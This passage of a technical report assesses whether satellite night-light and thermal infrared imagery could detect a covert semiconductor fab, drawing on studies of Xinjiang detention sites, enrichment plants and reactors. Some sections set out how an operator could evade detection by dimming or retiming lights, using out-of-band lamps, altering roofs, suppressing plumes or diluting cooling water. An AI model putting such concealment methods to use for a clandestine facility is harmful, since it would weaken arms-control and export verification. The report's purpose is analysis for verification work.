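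To convert lamp power into radiance, follow the light from the lamp to the satellite. Cao and Bai take 30% of an LED lamp's electricity to become light, of which 66% falls inside the VIIRS band. Assume that half of this lands on the pavement, which reflects 18% of it, the figure they use for a bridge deck. About 570 W then goes back up. If the whole site lies in one pixel and the air transmits 80% of the light, the radiance is:

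radiance in W/m²/sr = 570 × 0.8 ÷ (π × 742²) = 0.00026, or 26 nW

The method probably overestimates the light slightly. For the Puerto Rico test it gives 0.6 nW, compared with a measured 0.43 nW. Cao and Bai used a similar calculation for the San Mateo Bridge in California and predicted 3.9 nW, while VIIRS recorded 3.3 nW.

The next table compares the fab with a distribution warehouse that has the same site and paved area. The warehouse has brighter lamps because lorries manoeuvre there at night. Its electrical load is calculated by assuming 9 hectares of floor using 70 kWh per square metre a year, about the American average for warehouses.

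| | 50 MW fab | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Lit pavement | 8 hectares | 8 hectares |
| Outdoor lamps | 32 kW | 48 kW |
| Average load of the whole site | 50 MW | 0.7 MW |
| Lamps as a share of that load | 0.06% | 7% |
| Radiance if the site fills one pixel | 26 nW | 40 nW |

The warehouse is brighter than the fab but uses about one seventieth of the electricity. The lighting assumptions could each be wrong by a factor of two without changing this result, because the light depends on the size of the yard and not on what happens indoors. A fab's building is largely windowless. Its most distinctive light is in the rooms where machines print patterns, which are lit yellow because blue light would expose the resist. A window into one of these rooms would glow amber at night, but it would face sideways rather than up towards a satellite, and a builder hiding a fab would leave it out.

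Most fabs stand in industrial parks, where they are harder to detect. *Variation of Individual Location Radiance in VIIRS DNB Monthly Composite Images* (2018) examines how steady the readings are over large light sources such as airports and prisons. Monthly values for one pixel typically scatter by 15 to 20% around their mean. In a pixel that already measures 40 nW, that is 6 to 8 nW. The medium fab's 26 nW would still stand out if the plot had been a dark field, but it would look like any other new building in the park. The small fab, with one hectare of lit pavement, would add about 3 nW. Even with a year of monthly images from before and another from after, the uncertainty in the difference would be about as large as the increase.

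### New lights on dark land

Night images have exposed hidden construction, most notably in Xinjiang, the region of western China where the government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs. Researchers at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute compared light maps from early 2017, just before most of the construction, with later ones, according to The China Project's *380 detention camps identified in Xinjiang, showing continued mass incarceration*. The Irish Times' *Night images reveal multiple new detention sites in China’s Xinjiang region* reports that new clusters of light in barely inhabited areas often turned out to be detention sites. The institute located 380 sites using the light maps along with daytime images, media reports and official documents.

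The method should work less well for a fab. Detention centres need bright perimeter lighting, and the searchers knew that the state was building them by the hundred. We also don't know how many of the new clusters were something else, only that they were "often" detention centres. A search with hundreds of targets can still be useful if it produces many false leads, but a country might have only one undeclared fab.

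Robinson and Mann (2021), in *Investigating the Growth of Detention Facilities in Xinjiang Using Nighttime Lighting*, followed the 380 known sites month by month for RAND, an American research organisation. They averaged VIIRS light within 200 m to 1 km of each site, choosing the distance to keep out neighbouring lights, and smoothed the results over ten months. Between 2016 and early 2019, 69% of the sites entered a long period of growth, which lasted 27 months on average and left them 370% brighter. The smoothing would matter little in a search for a fab, because fabs take years to build. But a 200 m circle is smaller than a VIIRS pixel, so some light from neighbouring sources always gets in.

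Dimming was harder to interpret. In a companion report, *Have Any of Xinjiang's Detention Facilities Closed?* (2021), Robinson and Mann picked out 51 sites whose light had fallen to roughly its pre-construction level. They checked these against nearly 400 daytime images and found evidence of closure at only 11. Some of the others had probably dimmed because construction had finished.

Construction is the brightest stage at a fab too. Suppose contractors work through the night under 50 lighting towers of 1.5 kW each, 70% of the light lands on the site, and the bare soil reflects 30% of it. The same calculation as before then gives about 140 nW for the site, five times the figure for the finished plant and at least 200 times the detection limit. An owner can avoid this by building only in daylight, but construction would take longer.

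A lit access road would be a second clue. If 100 W lamps stand every 40 m along a 5 km road, each VIIRS pixel on the route gains about 1.5 nW. On dark land, the road would appear as a line of six or seven faint pixels ending in a bright one. SDGSAT-1 could show the road more sharply, but it might also miss it. *Evaluating the Potential of SDGSAT-1 Glimmer Imagery for Urban Road Detection*, by Wang, Huang and Wu, found that only about 64% of urban roads were detectable in the satellite's images.

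Software could search a whole country for such changes. *Continuous monitoring of nighttime light changes based on daily NASA's Black Marble* proposes an algorithm that checks every grid cell in the daily data and flags lasting changes. A country of 500,000 km², about the size of Spain, has roughly three million cells at Spain's latitude. If one cell in a thousand changes each year, analysts would get 3,000 alerts a year, nearly all from mines, greenhouses, housing and roads. They could sort most of these with ordinary daytime images, which would also show a fab's cleared ground and steel frame. Night lights are still useful because a computer can scan them every day at almost no cost, which would help analysts decide where to take sharper images.

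Night-time light images can also track blackouts, as when researchers used Black Marble to follow the return of electricity to Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria in 2017. A site that stays bright while its district is dark must have its own generators, but its lights are no evidence of a 50 MW load. The medium fab's yard lamps need only 32 kW, which a small diesel generator can supply.

### Turning the lights down

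Shielded lamps, which send no light above the horizontal, help only a little because the 26 nW estimate already includes only light reflected from the pavement. To hide on dark land, the operator has to use fewer or weaker lamps. To stay below 0.5 nW, the medium fab could use only about 600 W of white LED lighting for the entire site, or a dozen 50 W lamps. That is very dark for a plant with a night shift, but covered walkways and motion-activated lamps would make it workable.

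An operator could hide some lighting from VIIRS by using wavelengths outside its band. Security cameras can work with infrared lamps at 940 nm, above the band's upper limit of 900 nm, and guards could see by pure blue lamps at 450 nm, below its lower limit. SDGSAT-1 has a blue channel and could record the blue lamps. The operator also knows when the satellites pass, and switching off the yard lights from midnight until three would hide them from VIIRS on most nights. But SDGSAT-1 crosses in mid-evening, when the lights would still be on, and comparing its images with those from VIIRS would show a yard that went dark every night, which would look odd.

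An operator hiding a fab in a lit industrial park would do better to leave the lights on, because an unlit plot among bright neighbours stands out more than another lit car park.

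## What have thermal infrared satellites detected at comparable plants?

Nearly all the electricity a fab uses becomes waste heat, and warm surfaces radiate some of that heat upwards as infrared light. Civilian satellites have measured this radiation for over forty years. The most careful studies of industrial sites cover uranium enrichment plants and reactors, and were part of work on verifying a ban on making nuclear weapons material. Since 2023 a British company has produced much sharper thermal images of refineries and a bitcoin mine.

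### How a satellite measures temperature

Objects cooler than 100 °C radiate mostly at wavelengths longer than 8 µm. The air is fairly transparent between 8 and 14 µm, so most thermal cameras work in that range. They measure radiance, the power arriving from a patch of ground in one direction and one band of wavelengths, which analysts then convert into a temperature. Bernstein (2001), in *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites*, gives the conversion for Landsat-5, an American satellite launched in 1984:

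T = K₂ ÷ ln(K₁ ÷ L + 1)

T is the temperature in kelvins and L is the radiance in milliwatts per square centimetre per steradian per micrometre. K₁ is 60.776 in the same units as L, and K₂ is 1,260.56 K. Landsat-5 stored each reading as a whole number from 0 to 255. A reading of 130 means a radiance of 0.853 and a temperature of 21.4 °C, and a reading of 131 means a temperature about 0.4 °C higher. In practice, analysts could distinguish temperatures 0.5 to 1 °C apart.

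The formula assumes a surface that emits as much radiation as physically possible. Real surfaces emit a fraction of that, called the emissivity, which is 0.85 or more for most non-metals. Bare metal emits far less and mostly reflects the cold sky, so a shiny metal roof looks much colder than it is. According to *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors* (Zhang and von Hippel, 2000), an equally warm roof and patch of ground beside it can seem 1 °C apart if their emissivities differ by 1.3%.

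Humidity causes another error, because water vapour absorbs part of the roof's radiation and emits some of its own. This can shift every temperature in an image by several degrees, but the shift cancels out when analysts compare a roof with the ground around it, provided the air is the same over both. Clouds block the view completely.

Wind and sun change the roof's actual temperature. Bernstein estimates that a steady wind of 6.7 m/s cools the roof of a hot plant by about 15 °C, while the sun can warm it by 10 to 15 °C. Even an empty building gets warmer than its surroundings in the sun, because a hollow building doesn't conduct heat away as the ground does. Calm nights are therefore best for detecting a plant's heat, although roofs and soil cool at different rates after sunset.

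Pixel size causes the last error. If a warm surface covers only a fraction f of a pixel, the camera averages it with the cooler ground in the rest:

apparent rise ≈ f × (surface temperature − background temperature)

A 1,000 m² roof that is 10 °C warmer than its surroundings raises the measured temperature of a 120 m pixel by 0.7 °C, which is barely detectable. The same roof would fill about 80 pixels at 3.5 m resolution, and most of them would show the full 10 °C difference.

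### The satellites in use

The last column of the table shows how large a surface 10 °C warmer than its surroundings must be to raise one pixel's temperature by 1 °C, according to this formula.

| Sensor | Pixel size | Revisit time | Warm area needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat-5 (retired) | 120 m | 16 days | 1,440 m² |
| Landsat-7 (retired) | 60 m | 16 days | 360 m² |
| ASTER, on NASA's Terra satellite | 90 m | 16 days | 810 m² |
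| Landsat 8 and 9 | 100 m | 8 days between them | 1,000 m² |
| ECOSTRESS, on the International Space Station | about 70 m | 1 to 5 days | 490 m² |
| SatVu's HotSat-2 | 3.5 m | 4 to 5 days if tasked (estimate) | 1.2 m² |

Landsat passes over in mid-morning, when the sun is already heating roofs, and takes fewer images at night. ECOSTRESS passes over at varying hours, including at night, but it is on the International Space Station, whose orbit stays within about 52° of the equator.

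Thermal images are coarse because the smallest detail a telescope can resolve grows in proportion to the wavelength. Infrared light at 10 µm has about twenty times the wavelength of visible light, so a telescope needs a mirror twenty times as wide for the same sharpness. SatVu, a London company, reduces the problem by using mid-wave infrared, at roughly 3 to 5 µm. At 4 µm the same telescope resolves detail two and a half times finer than at 10 µm. However, a surface at 27 °C emits only about a fourteenth as much radiation at 4 µm as at 10 µm, and by day reflected sunlight adds to the signal. The method therefore works best at night or with very hot equipment such as furnaces and flares.

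By the latest accounts, SatVu has one working satellite. Its first, HotSat-1, launched in June 2023 with a mid-wave infrared camera of 3.5 m resolution, according to the European Space Agency, and stopped working that December, according to eoPortal's *Satellite Vu*. The World Meteorological Organization's *HOTSAT-2* lists its successor as operational since its launch on 30 March 2026. HotSat-2 orbits at 512 km and crosses the equator at noon and midnight. It began paid service on 29 June, and SatVu plans to launch HotSat-3 later in the year, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). The company wants ten or more satellites within two to three years, which could observe an important site up to 20 times a day.

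SatVu's chief executive, Anthony Baker, describes its cameras as 30 times more powerful than Landsat's in The National's *Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings* (2026). That is about the ratio of the pixel widths, 100 m to 3.5 m, and doesn't mean that the cameras detect smaller temperature differences. A HotSat-2 scene covers only 16 km², while a Landsat-5 image covers about 31,000 km², so a searcher would use HotSat-2 to check a site that was already under suspicion.

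### Two mornings over Portsmouth

Bernstein, a physicist at Sandia National Laboratories, wanted to know whether free or cheap satellite images could show that an enrichment plant was running. He chose the gaseous diffusion plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, where he could check the images against the plant's records. Zhang and von Hippel put the plant's typical load at about 1,000 MW, five times that of the large reference fab. The plant had three process buildings of 11 to 13 hectares each. The compressors stood on the upper floor, right under the roof, and roof vents let hot air out. Bernstein assumed the air at the ceiling was 60 °C, based partly on conversations with plant officials. A French diffusion plant at Tricastin had reported 80 °C.

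The archive held about 200 Landsat images of the site from 1988 to 1998. Bernstein discarded the cloudy and damaged ones and those he could not preview, which left 50, or about five a year. He picked two, both taken at about 9:45 in the morning. When the first was taken, on 16 February 1991, the plant was making weapons-grade uranium and a breeze was blowing. When the second was taken, on 12 March 1994, the air was calm and the plant was making only reactor-grade uranium. That required fewer stages (the units that each enrich the gas a little), so the operators had shut down 85 to 90% of those in Building 326.

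Bernstein traced the buildings' outlines in the visible bands, averaged a central patch of each roof, assumed an emissivity of 0.9, and subtracted the average temperature of the whole scene.

| | Roof, 1991 (windy) | Above scene average | Roof, 1994 (calm) | Above scene average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building 333 | 4.1 °C | 11.8 °C | 26.1 °C | 21.7 °C |
| Building 330 | 3.9 °C | 11.6 °C | 24.1 °C | 19.7 °C |
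| Building 326 | 3.4 °C | 11.1 °C | 22.1 °C | 17.7 °C |
| Scene average | −7.7 °C | | 4.4 °C | |

The roofs stood out clearly in both images. Bernstein reports statistical errors of 0.2 to 0.7 °C, but these are too small because the 30 pixels in each patch were not independent measurements. The image supplier had interpolated these 28.5 m pixels from the original 120 m pixels, and all 30 together cover less area than two original pixels.

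### The heat that comes through the roof

To find out how much of the warmth came from inside, Bernstein set the heat passing up through the roof equal to the heat that the roof loses to still air and by radiation:

K × (T_int − T_roof) ÷ Δx = C × (T_roof − T_air) + εσ × (T_roof⁴ − T_air⁴)

The left side is the heat conducted through a roof of thickness Δx = 0.1 m and conductivity K = 0.5 W/(m·°C). On the right, C = 10 W/(m²·°C) is the rate at which still air removes heat, ε = 0.9 is the emissivity, and σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/(m²·K⁴). T_int is the air temperature under the ceiling. Temperatures in the last term are in kelvins.

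If the temperature under the ceiling is 60 °C, the equation gives a roof 14 °C warmer than the outdoor air on a 4 °C day, 11 °C warmer at 15 °C, and 6 °C warmer at 35 °C. With these constants, the roof is always warmer than the outdoor air by about a quarter of the difference between the ceiling and outdoor temperatures.

The equation does not include the plant's power. On the 4 °C day, about 210 W passed through each square metre of roof, while the plant's load was about 2,600 W per square metre of building, based on Zhang and von Hippel's figures. The other 92% or so of the heat left through the vents and cooling towers. Roof temperature therefore depends on how hot the ceiling is and how well the roof insulates, and is a poor guide to the plant's power. The roofs at Portsmouth were hot because the process ran hot, whereas a fab keeps its cleanroom near 21 °C.

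Bernstein then added sunlight of 330 W/m² and assumed that the roof absorbed a quarter of it. The predicted temperature for 1994 rose from 18 to 23 °C, close to the measured 22 to 26 °C. He calls the agreement fortuitous, because nobody had measured how much sunlight the roofs absorbed. Dark gravel might absorb 70%, and the same equation would then predict that an unheated building would be about 12 °C warmer than the air by mid-morning.

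In March 1994, Building 326 was 17.7 °C warmer than the scene average, even though most of its machinery was off. Heaters on its pipes may have kept it warm, or the sun may have supplied much of the heat. Either way, a test that asked only whether a roof was hotter than its surroundings would have classed a nearly idle building as running. Bernstein acknowledges that neither image shows a building with no internal activity, and suggests using night images to remove the sun's effect. He still concludes that, in clear weather for most of the year, analysts could very likely tell that a large diffusion plant was operating. That conclusion is more convincing for a whole plant, with its steam plumes, than for one roof.

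### The shutdown that he could not prove

Comparing the buildings with each other should have removed some of these errors. Building 333 was 0.6 °C warmer than Building 326 in 1991. By 1994, after the shutdown, the difference had grown to 4.0 °C, as one would expect.

However, Building 326 is only 168 m wide, less than one and a half original pixels, so the colder ground around it probably lowered its reading. Bernstein estimates that this effect and the supplier's smoothing could together account for about 2 °C of the gap. A 5% change in one roof's emissivity could account for another 2 to 3 °C. The gap between Buildings 333 and 330 also grew, from 0.2 to 2.0 °C, even though the plant still needed both to make reactor-grade uranium. Bernstein therefore does not claim that the images prove the shutdown. Detecting such a change would take finer pixels, calm and dry weather, and occasional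 on-site measurements of the roofs' emissivity.

Five usable images a year would be enough for a diffusion plant, since restarting part of one takes months. But the host state could tamper with the thermal signature by changing the roof's surface or insulation, moving cooling towers so that their steam drifts over the buildings, putting unrelated heat sources nearby, or piping the heat to another part of the site. Bernstein concludes that thermal images could trigger an inspection, help inspectors prepare for one, or reduce the number of inspections needed, but could not serve as a stand-alone check.

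### Plants that were too small or too cool

Bernstein's rough rule was that a building must cover about ten pixels to be reliably detected, which is 14 hectares with Landsat-5 and 3.6 hectares with Landsat-7. Only diffusion plants are that large. By his figures, a centrifuge plant with the same enrichment capacity uses about a tenth of the power and has about a tenth of the roof area, so it would cover at most one Landsat-5 pixel. He thought detecting such plants would require pixels about half as wide as Landsat-7's.

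HotSat-2 passes that test easily, since ten of its pixels cover only 120 m². But a roof can still be too cool to detect. Zhang and von Hippel describe an early centrifuge plant at Almelo in the Netherlands, which covered about 120 by 120 m and gave off 150 to 460 W per square metre, between a sixth and a seventeenth of Portsmouth's figure. They also give its total heat as 100 to 500 kW, but this must be a slip, because the heat per square metre and the area imply 2 to 7 MW, about the load of the small reference fab. Bhupendra Jasani and colleagues found no convincing thermal signature in a Landsat-5 image of Almelo and a sister plant at Gronau in Germany, taken on 19 July 1992. The plants may have been idle that day, but Zhang and von Hippel think it more likely that their roofs were too cool.

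China's larger diffusion plant at Lanzhou also did not show up in a Landsat-5 thermal image from 3 February 1989. At full capacity, it would have drawn about 86 MW and given off about as much heat per square metre as Portsmouth. The building was about 600 m long but only 60 m wide, or half a pixel, and China had stopped making weapons-grade uranium there in 1987, so it is unclear whether the sensor missed a working plant or the plant was idle.

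### Vapour plumes and warm water

Cooling equipment releases more heat than the roof does, and from a smaller area. Zhang and von Hippel looked for the vapour plumes above wet cooling towers. Water vapour radiates at wavelengths that vapour higher up absorbs, but droplets also radiate at wavelengths that pass through the air. A thermal camera therefore detects only plumes that contain droplets, which the eye could also see in daylight. Unlike a visible-light camera, it works at night and can distinguish warm vapour from snow.

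The paper's main example is a pair of Soviet plutonium reactors at Tomsk-7 (now Seversk), where each tower removed 200 to 250 MW. On a 20 °C day with 80% humidity, the calculated length of the visible plume is 50 m in turbulent air and 500 m in very still air. At 50% humidity, it is 20 to 200 m. Even if droplets formed only in the mouth of the tower, 700 m² of vapour would be about 14.5 °C warmer than the ground. By the mixed-pixel formula, that would raise the temperature of a Landsat-5 pixel by 0.7 °C, an ASTER pixel by 1.3 °C and a Landsat-7 pixel by 2.8 °C.

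Smaller towers in dry air are harder to detect. Israel's Dimona reactor, which releases perhaps 70 MW of heat, sits in a desert and has a cooling tower with two fan-driven vents. Zhang and von Hippel thought satellites would probably struggle to verify its shutdown. Pakistan's Khushab reactor is about the same size. A commercial image with 1 m pixels from February 2000 barely showed vapour over some of its vents, but that was enough to confirm that the reactor was running. Both reactors give off roughly as much heat as the medium reference fab draws in electricity.

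An operator could also eliminate the plume by mixing outside air into the exhaust to reduce its humidity by about 10%, but the tower would lose much of its cooling capacity unless the outside air were very dry.

An image of the Lanzhou diffusion plant from 5 February 2000, with 1 m pixels, showed no vapour over sixteen cooling-tower cells, while plumes rose beside a coal-fired plant nearby. Since the weather that morning allowed plumes to form, the diffusion plant was probably not operating. This test works only if the analyst already knows which towers serve which building.

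Warm water is the easiest of these signatures to detect. Landsat-5 images of Lake Kyzyltash, in the Urals, show that water from the Soviet plutonium complex was up to 10 °C warmer than the rest of the lake in August 1987 and up to 15 °C warmer in May 1993. By 1993 the Russians had reportedly shut down all five plutonium reactors there, so Zhang and von Hippel attribute the later plume to reactors making tritium, another weapons material. An analyst could tell from the heat that something large was running, but not what it made.

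Chernobyl allows a cleaner before-and-after comparison. Landsat-5 recorded the warm surface of the plant's roughly 20 km² cooling pond on 22 April 1986, four days before the accident, and imaged the pond again on 8 May, after operation had stopped. Zhang and von Hippel estimate that a pond needs about 3.7 km² for each gigawatt of heat, assuming water enters at 35 °C, leaves at 25 °C and would settle at 20 °C without the plant.

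These reactors released thousands of megawatts. A reactor that releases 1 GW of heat and warms its cooling water by 15 °C needs 16 m³ of water a second. To reduce the warming to 0.2 °C, the smallest difference ASTER can detect, an operator would have to dilute the water 75-fold. The operator could, for instance, release it through a long pipe with many holes on the bed of a river that carries 1,200 m³ a second. The Yenisei, which cooled three Soviet reactors, carries several thousand. A river carrying 60 m³ a second could dilute 50 MW of heat to the same 0.2 °C.

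### SatVu's pictures

The most relevant image shows a bitcoin mine at Rockdale, Texas. A bitcoin mine is a building or campus full of computers that compete to process bitcoin transactions, and like a fab, it turns all its electricity into heat. SatVu (2025) released the image on 16 December 2025 and described it as showing "near-real-time activity" inside the site. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that the company did not name the mine, but that Riot Platforms has a 700 MW mine at Rockdale, reportedly the largest in the US. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* confirms that HotSat-1 took the picture. That satellite had failed two years before the release, so the activity dated from 2023.

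SatVu claims that the image shows distinct heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and which parts of the site were active or dormant. This is plausible with 3.5 m pixels and a load fourteen times that of the medium reference fab. But nobody has published the temperatures, the weather or the mine's power draw at that moment, so readers can't check how reliably SatVu tells active areas from dormant ones. The 700 MW is also the site's full consumption, and the load may have been lower when the image was taken, because bitcoin mines in Texas often switch machines off when electricity is expensive. Bernstein could compare the roofs he studied with the plant's own records, and so avoided claiming too much.

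SatVu's sales page *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) goes further. It offers investors "continuous" monitoring in any weather and claims that heat often reveals a data centre's start-up days or weeks before a public announcement. SatVu had no working satellite when the page appeared in January 2026, and clouds block mid-wave infrared.

SatVu has since released images from HotSat-2. *SatVu releases first light imagery from HotSat-2* (2026), published by the British aerospace trade body ADS, shows the Hermanos Díaz refinery in Cuba on 25 April 2026, two days before the government announced the first fuel refined there from domestic crude. *SatVu reveals refinery activity in first HotSat-2 images* (Tarre, 2026) adds the Jamnagar refinery in India and a gas plant on Barrow Island, Australia. SatVu itself interpreted the images. Refineries are also easy to detect in thermal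 images, because their furnaces and flares run at hundreds of degrees.

Baker also told The National that SatVu's images of Yongbyon, North Korea's nuclear research site, showed increased activity as the plant drew cooling water from the river. That is the same signature as at Lake Kyzyltash, but the claim comes without figures.

### Data centres in Ajman and Memphis

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a 2026 study by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that has long studied nuclear sites from satellite images, examined two data centres. It used visible-light images, so it is not evidence about heat, but it shows how much an analyst can learn without thermal images. The first case is a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A free image with 10 m pixels confirmed the start of digging in October 2024. The owner, Khazna,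 announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and in August the steel was still only nearing completion. According to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

The second case is Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Analysts identified a third substation and inferred from its size that it could supply about 150 MW, which matched the local utility's later statement. The research group Epoch AI estimates a site's power by counting its cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. This method gave 200 to 500 MW for Colossus, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW. Aerial photographs also showed 35 gas turbines at the site, where xAI had permission for 15.

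Both sites were known in advance. According to the study, images of this kind are poorly suited to finding unknown data centres, because the buildings may be too generic and smaller centres can be inside existing buildings. The study lists thermal images as a subject for future research and suggests that data hall walls and roofs, chillers and substations might all give off detectable heat.

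## How warm would a working fab look from above?

The diffusion plant at Portsmouth stood out in thermal images because its process had to run hot. As Zhang and von Hippel explain, uranium hexafluoride gas condenses or freezes if it cools too far, so diffusion plants typically keep it above 70 °C. Chipmakers, by contrast, hold their cleanrooms at about 22 °C all year and remove heat from the building as fast as the tools produce it. Most of that heat leaves the site through a few small openings, at temperatures below that of a warm bath.

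### From the tools to the open air

In the medium reference fab, the chillers move about 42 of the 50 MW of heat from water circuits at 20 °C or less into the tower water. The tower water may reach 30 or 35 °C so the towers can still shed the heat on a summer afternoon.

Much of the other 8 MW leaves with exhaust air. A plant of this size might blow out roughly 200 m³ of air a second. At 22 °C, each cubic metre carries about 22 kJ more than outdoor air at 4 °C, so the stacks release about 4 MW on a cold day and almost none on a mild one. At 15 m/s, the air needs only 13 m² of openings, which would warm a 100 m pixel by 0.02 °C on the cold day. In a 3.5 m pixel, a stack 2 m wide could add 4 or 5 °C in winter if the camera looks straight down it. Clean warm air hardly radiates in the bands these cameras use, so the signal would come from the stack's inner walls.

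Some smaller objects are hotter. The flue of a gas boiler might be 1 m wide and 100 °C warmer than the air, which would raise the temperature reading of a 3.5 m pixel by about 6 °C. The main transformers can run 20 °C or more above the air and would each fill two or three pixels. A sharp thermal image of a fab might therefore show the boiler house and the substation more clearly than the building where the chips are made.

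Per square metre of roof, a fab gives off about as much heat as a diffusion plant. If the medium fab has 4 hectares of roof, it releases 1,250 W per square metre, about half the 2,600 W of the Portsmouth diffusion plant. Micron's planned fabs at Clay would release about 4,100 W on the worst-case estimate of their load. An ordinary American office building uses about 70 W per square metre, according to Zhang and von Hippel. Judging by these numbers alone, a fab's roof should be easy to see in a thermal image.

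### The roof

To a good approximation, Bernstein's roof equation for Portsmouth reduces to:

roof temperature − air temperature ≈ U × (ceiling temperature − air temperature) ÷ (U + h)

U is the rate at which heat passes through each square metre of roof per degree of temperature difference, and h is the rate, in the same units, at which the outer surface loses heat to still air and by radiation. Bernstein's constants give U = 5 W/(m²·°C), and h is about 14 on a cold day and 16 on a hot one. The table compares the 60 °C he assumed under the ceiling with a cleanroom's 22 °C, first under his roof and then under one with 10 cm of modern foam insulation, for which U is about 0.25.

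| Outdoor air | 60 °C ceiling, Bernstein's roof | 22 °C ceiling, Bernstein's roof | 22 °C ceiling, insulated roof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 °C | 14 °C warmer | 4.6 °C warmer | 0.3 °C warmer |
| 15 °C | 11 °C warmer | 1.8 °C warmer | 0.1 °C warmer |
| 35 °C | 6 °C warmer | 3.1 °C cooler | 0.2 °C cooler |

An old, badly insulated fab would be detectable in winter if its roof filled enough pixels. A modern fab's temperature difference of 0.3 °C would be too small to detect, because Landsat's practical limit is 0.5 to 1 °C. On a 4 °C day, about 4.5 W would pass through each square metre of insulated roof, or 0.2 MW over the medium fab's 4 hectares. That is 0.4% of the fab's heat, compared with about 8% at Portsmouth.

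The space directly under a fab's roof may be warmer than the cleanroom, because fans and ducts run through it. If it were 30 °C, it would warm the insulated roof by 0.4 °C instead of 0.3 °C. Placing the vacuum pumps below the cleanroom also helps keep a fab's roof cool, whereas Portsmouth's compressors sat under the roof.

On the clear, calm nights that suit thermal imaging best, the roof may look colder than the ground around it. In the equation, the roof radiates to surroundings at air temperature, but a clear sky is effectively about 20 °C colder. This can cool an insulated roof to about 5 °C below air temperature. Bare ground cools less because heat rises from the soil beneath. The roof of a warehouse heated to 18 °C would cool in the same way, and no satellite could tell the two roofs apart by the heat coming through them.

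In daytime images, sunlight can hide the fab's own heat. In strong sun, a dark roof may absorb 400 W more per square metre than a white one, about ninety times the heat that leaks through the fab's insulated roof in winter. A surface-temperature map of a chipmaking district such as Hsinchu or Tainan in Taiwan could separate the science park from the farmland around it, because roofs and asphalt get hotter than wet fields, but the park would look hot even if every fab in it had shut down. An analyst would learn more by comparing night images of the same buildings before and after a fab started up, or by using images with pixels small enough to pick out the cooling towers.

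### How hot is the air leaving a cooling tower?

Most industrial towers consist of a row of separate units, called cells, each with a fan on top. The air leaving a cell is nearly saturated with water vapour, and Zhang and von Hippel's heat balance gives its temperature:

p = j × [0.001 × (T_out − T_air) + 2.4 × (F_out − F_air)]

Here p is the heat removed in megawatts per square metre of tower mouth, and j is the mass of air passing through each square metre in kilograms per second. F is the fraction of the air's mass that is water vapour, which for saturated air depends only on temperature. The paper applies the equation to tall reactor towers, where warm air rises by itself. In a tower with fans, the fans set j.

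Suppose a fab's cell is 8 m square with a fan opening 6 m wide, and removes 7 MW. This works out to about 0.25 MW per square metre of opening, close to the 0.3 MW they used for the Soviet reactors at Tomsk-7. If the air leaves at 6 m/s, j is about 7 kg, and the equation gives these temperatures:

| Weather | Air temperature | Relative humidity | Air leaving the tower | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
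| Cold and damp | 4 °C | 80% | 18 °C | +14 °C |
| Mild | 15 °C | 70% | 24 °C | +9 °C |
| Hot and humid | 30 °C | 70% | 33 °C | +3 °C |
| Hot and dry | 38 °C | 20% | 30 °C | −8 °C |

It is therefore reasonable to assume that towers are 10 °C warmer than their surroundings in spring and autumn, but that figure is too low for winter. In a humid summer the difference nearly disappears. On a dry desert afternoon, the air leaving the tower is colder than the air around it, because the heat leaves as vapour. In a thermal satellite image of a Phoenix fab on a July afternoon, the cooling towers might be the coolest objects on the site.

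The small fab would probably use air-cooled chillers, whose fans blow out air about 10 °C warmer than the intake all year, whatever the weather. Four or five chillers would have about 130 m² of warm surface, or eleven pixels at 3.5 m resolution. A builder who gives up cooling towers to save water or avoid vapour would therefore make the plant easier to see in a summer thermal image.

### How much of a pixel does a tower fill?

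A cell 15 m square covers 225 m², or about 2% of a 100 m pixel. If the whole cell were 10 °C warmer than the ground, it would raise that pixel's temperature by 0.2 °C, too little for Landsat to detect. Twenty cells in one pixel would raise it by 4.5 °C, which would be obvious. At 3.5 m resolution, a single cell covers about 18 pixels, and an analyst could see its outline.

That example makes a fab look easier to spot than it would be. First, the warm part of a cell is mainly the fan opening, which takes up less than half of the top. Second, a fab doesn't need twenty cells of that size. Twelve cells about that wide can serve a gas-fired power station that rejects 400 to 700 MW of heat, so twenty would suit a plant rejecting around a gigawatt. The next table uses the smaller 7 MW cell, counts only the fan openings as warm, and assumes the cold, damp day from the previous table. It treats the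 small fab as if it had a wet tower.

| Reference fab | Heat sent to towers | Cells running | Area of fan openings | Rise in one 100 m pixel | Openings in 3.5 m pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 5 MW | 4.2 MW | 1 | 28 m² | 0.03 °C | 2 |
| Medium, 50 MW | 42 MW | 6 | 170 m² | 0.2 °C | 14 |
| Large, 200 MW | 168 MW | 24 | 680 m² | 1.0 °C | 55 |

Landsat might barely detect the large fab's towers in winter, if all 24 cells fell within one pixel and the ground around them were uniform. In a humid summer the temperature rise would be 0.2 °C. The medium fab's temperature rise would be below the detection limit in every season unless vapour plumes enlarged the warm area.

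Spreading the heat over more cells would do little to hide it from Landsat. If the medium fab ran twelve cells at half load, each would be about 7.5 °C warmer than the air instead of 14 °C, but the warm area would double, so the pixel would look almost the same. The weaker contrast would make the cells harder to detect with a thermal camera with 3.5 m pixels, but twelve cells are easier than six to count in an ordinary photograph.

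SatVu's camera has pixels of that size, but its mid-wave infrared band is weakest for cool surfaces, and a fab's fan openings would be only 18 °C on a winter night. They should still be visible against ground at 4 °C if the camera can detect a difference of two or three degrees.

### From a warm tower to a number of megawatts

Aleman and Garrett (2015), in *Operational Cooling Tower Model (CTTool v1.0)*, describe a program they wrote at Savannah River National Laboratory to estimate a plant's heat output from the temperature of its cooling towers. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government, sponsored the work. It was interested in sites that might be making weapons of mass destruction.

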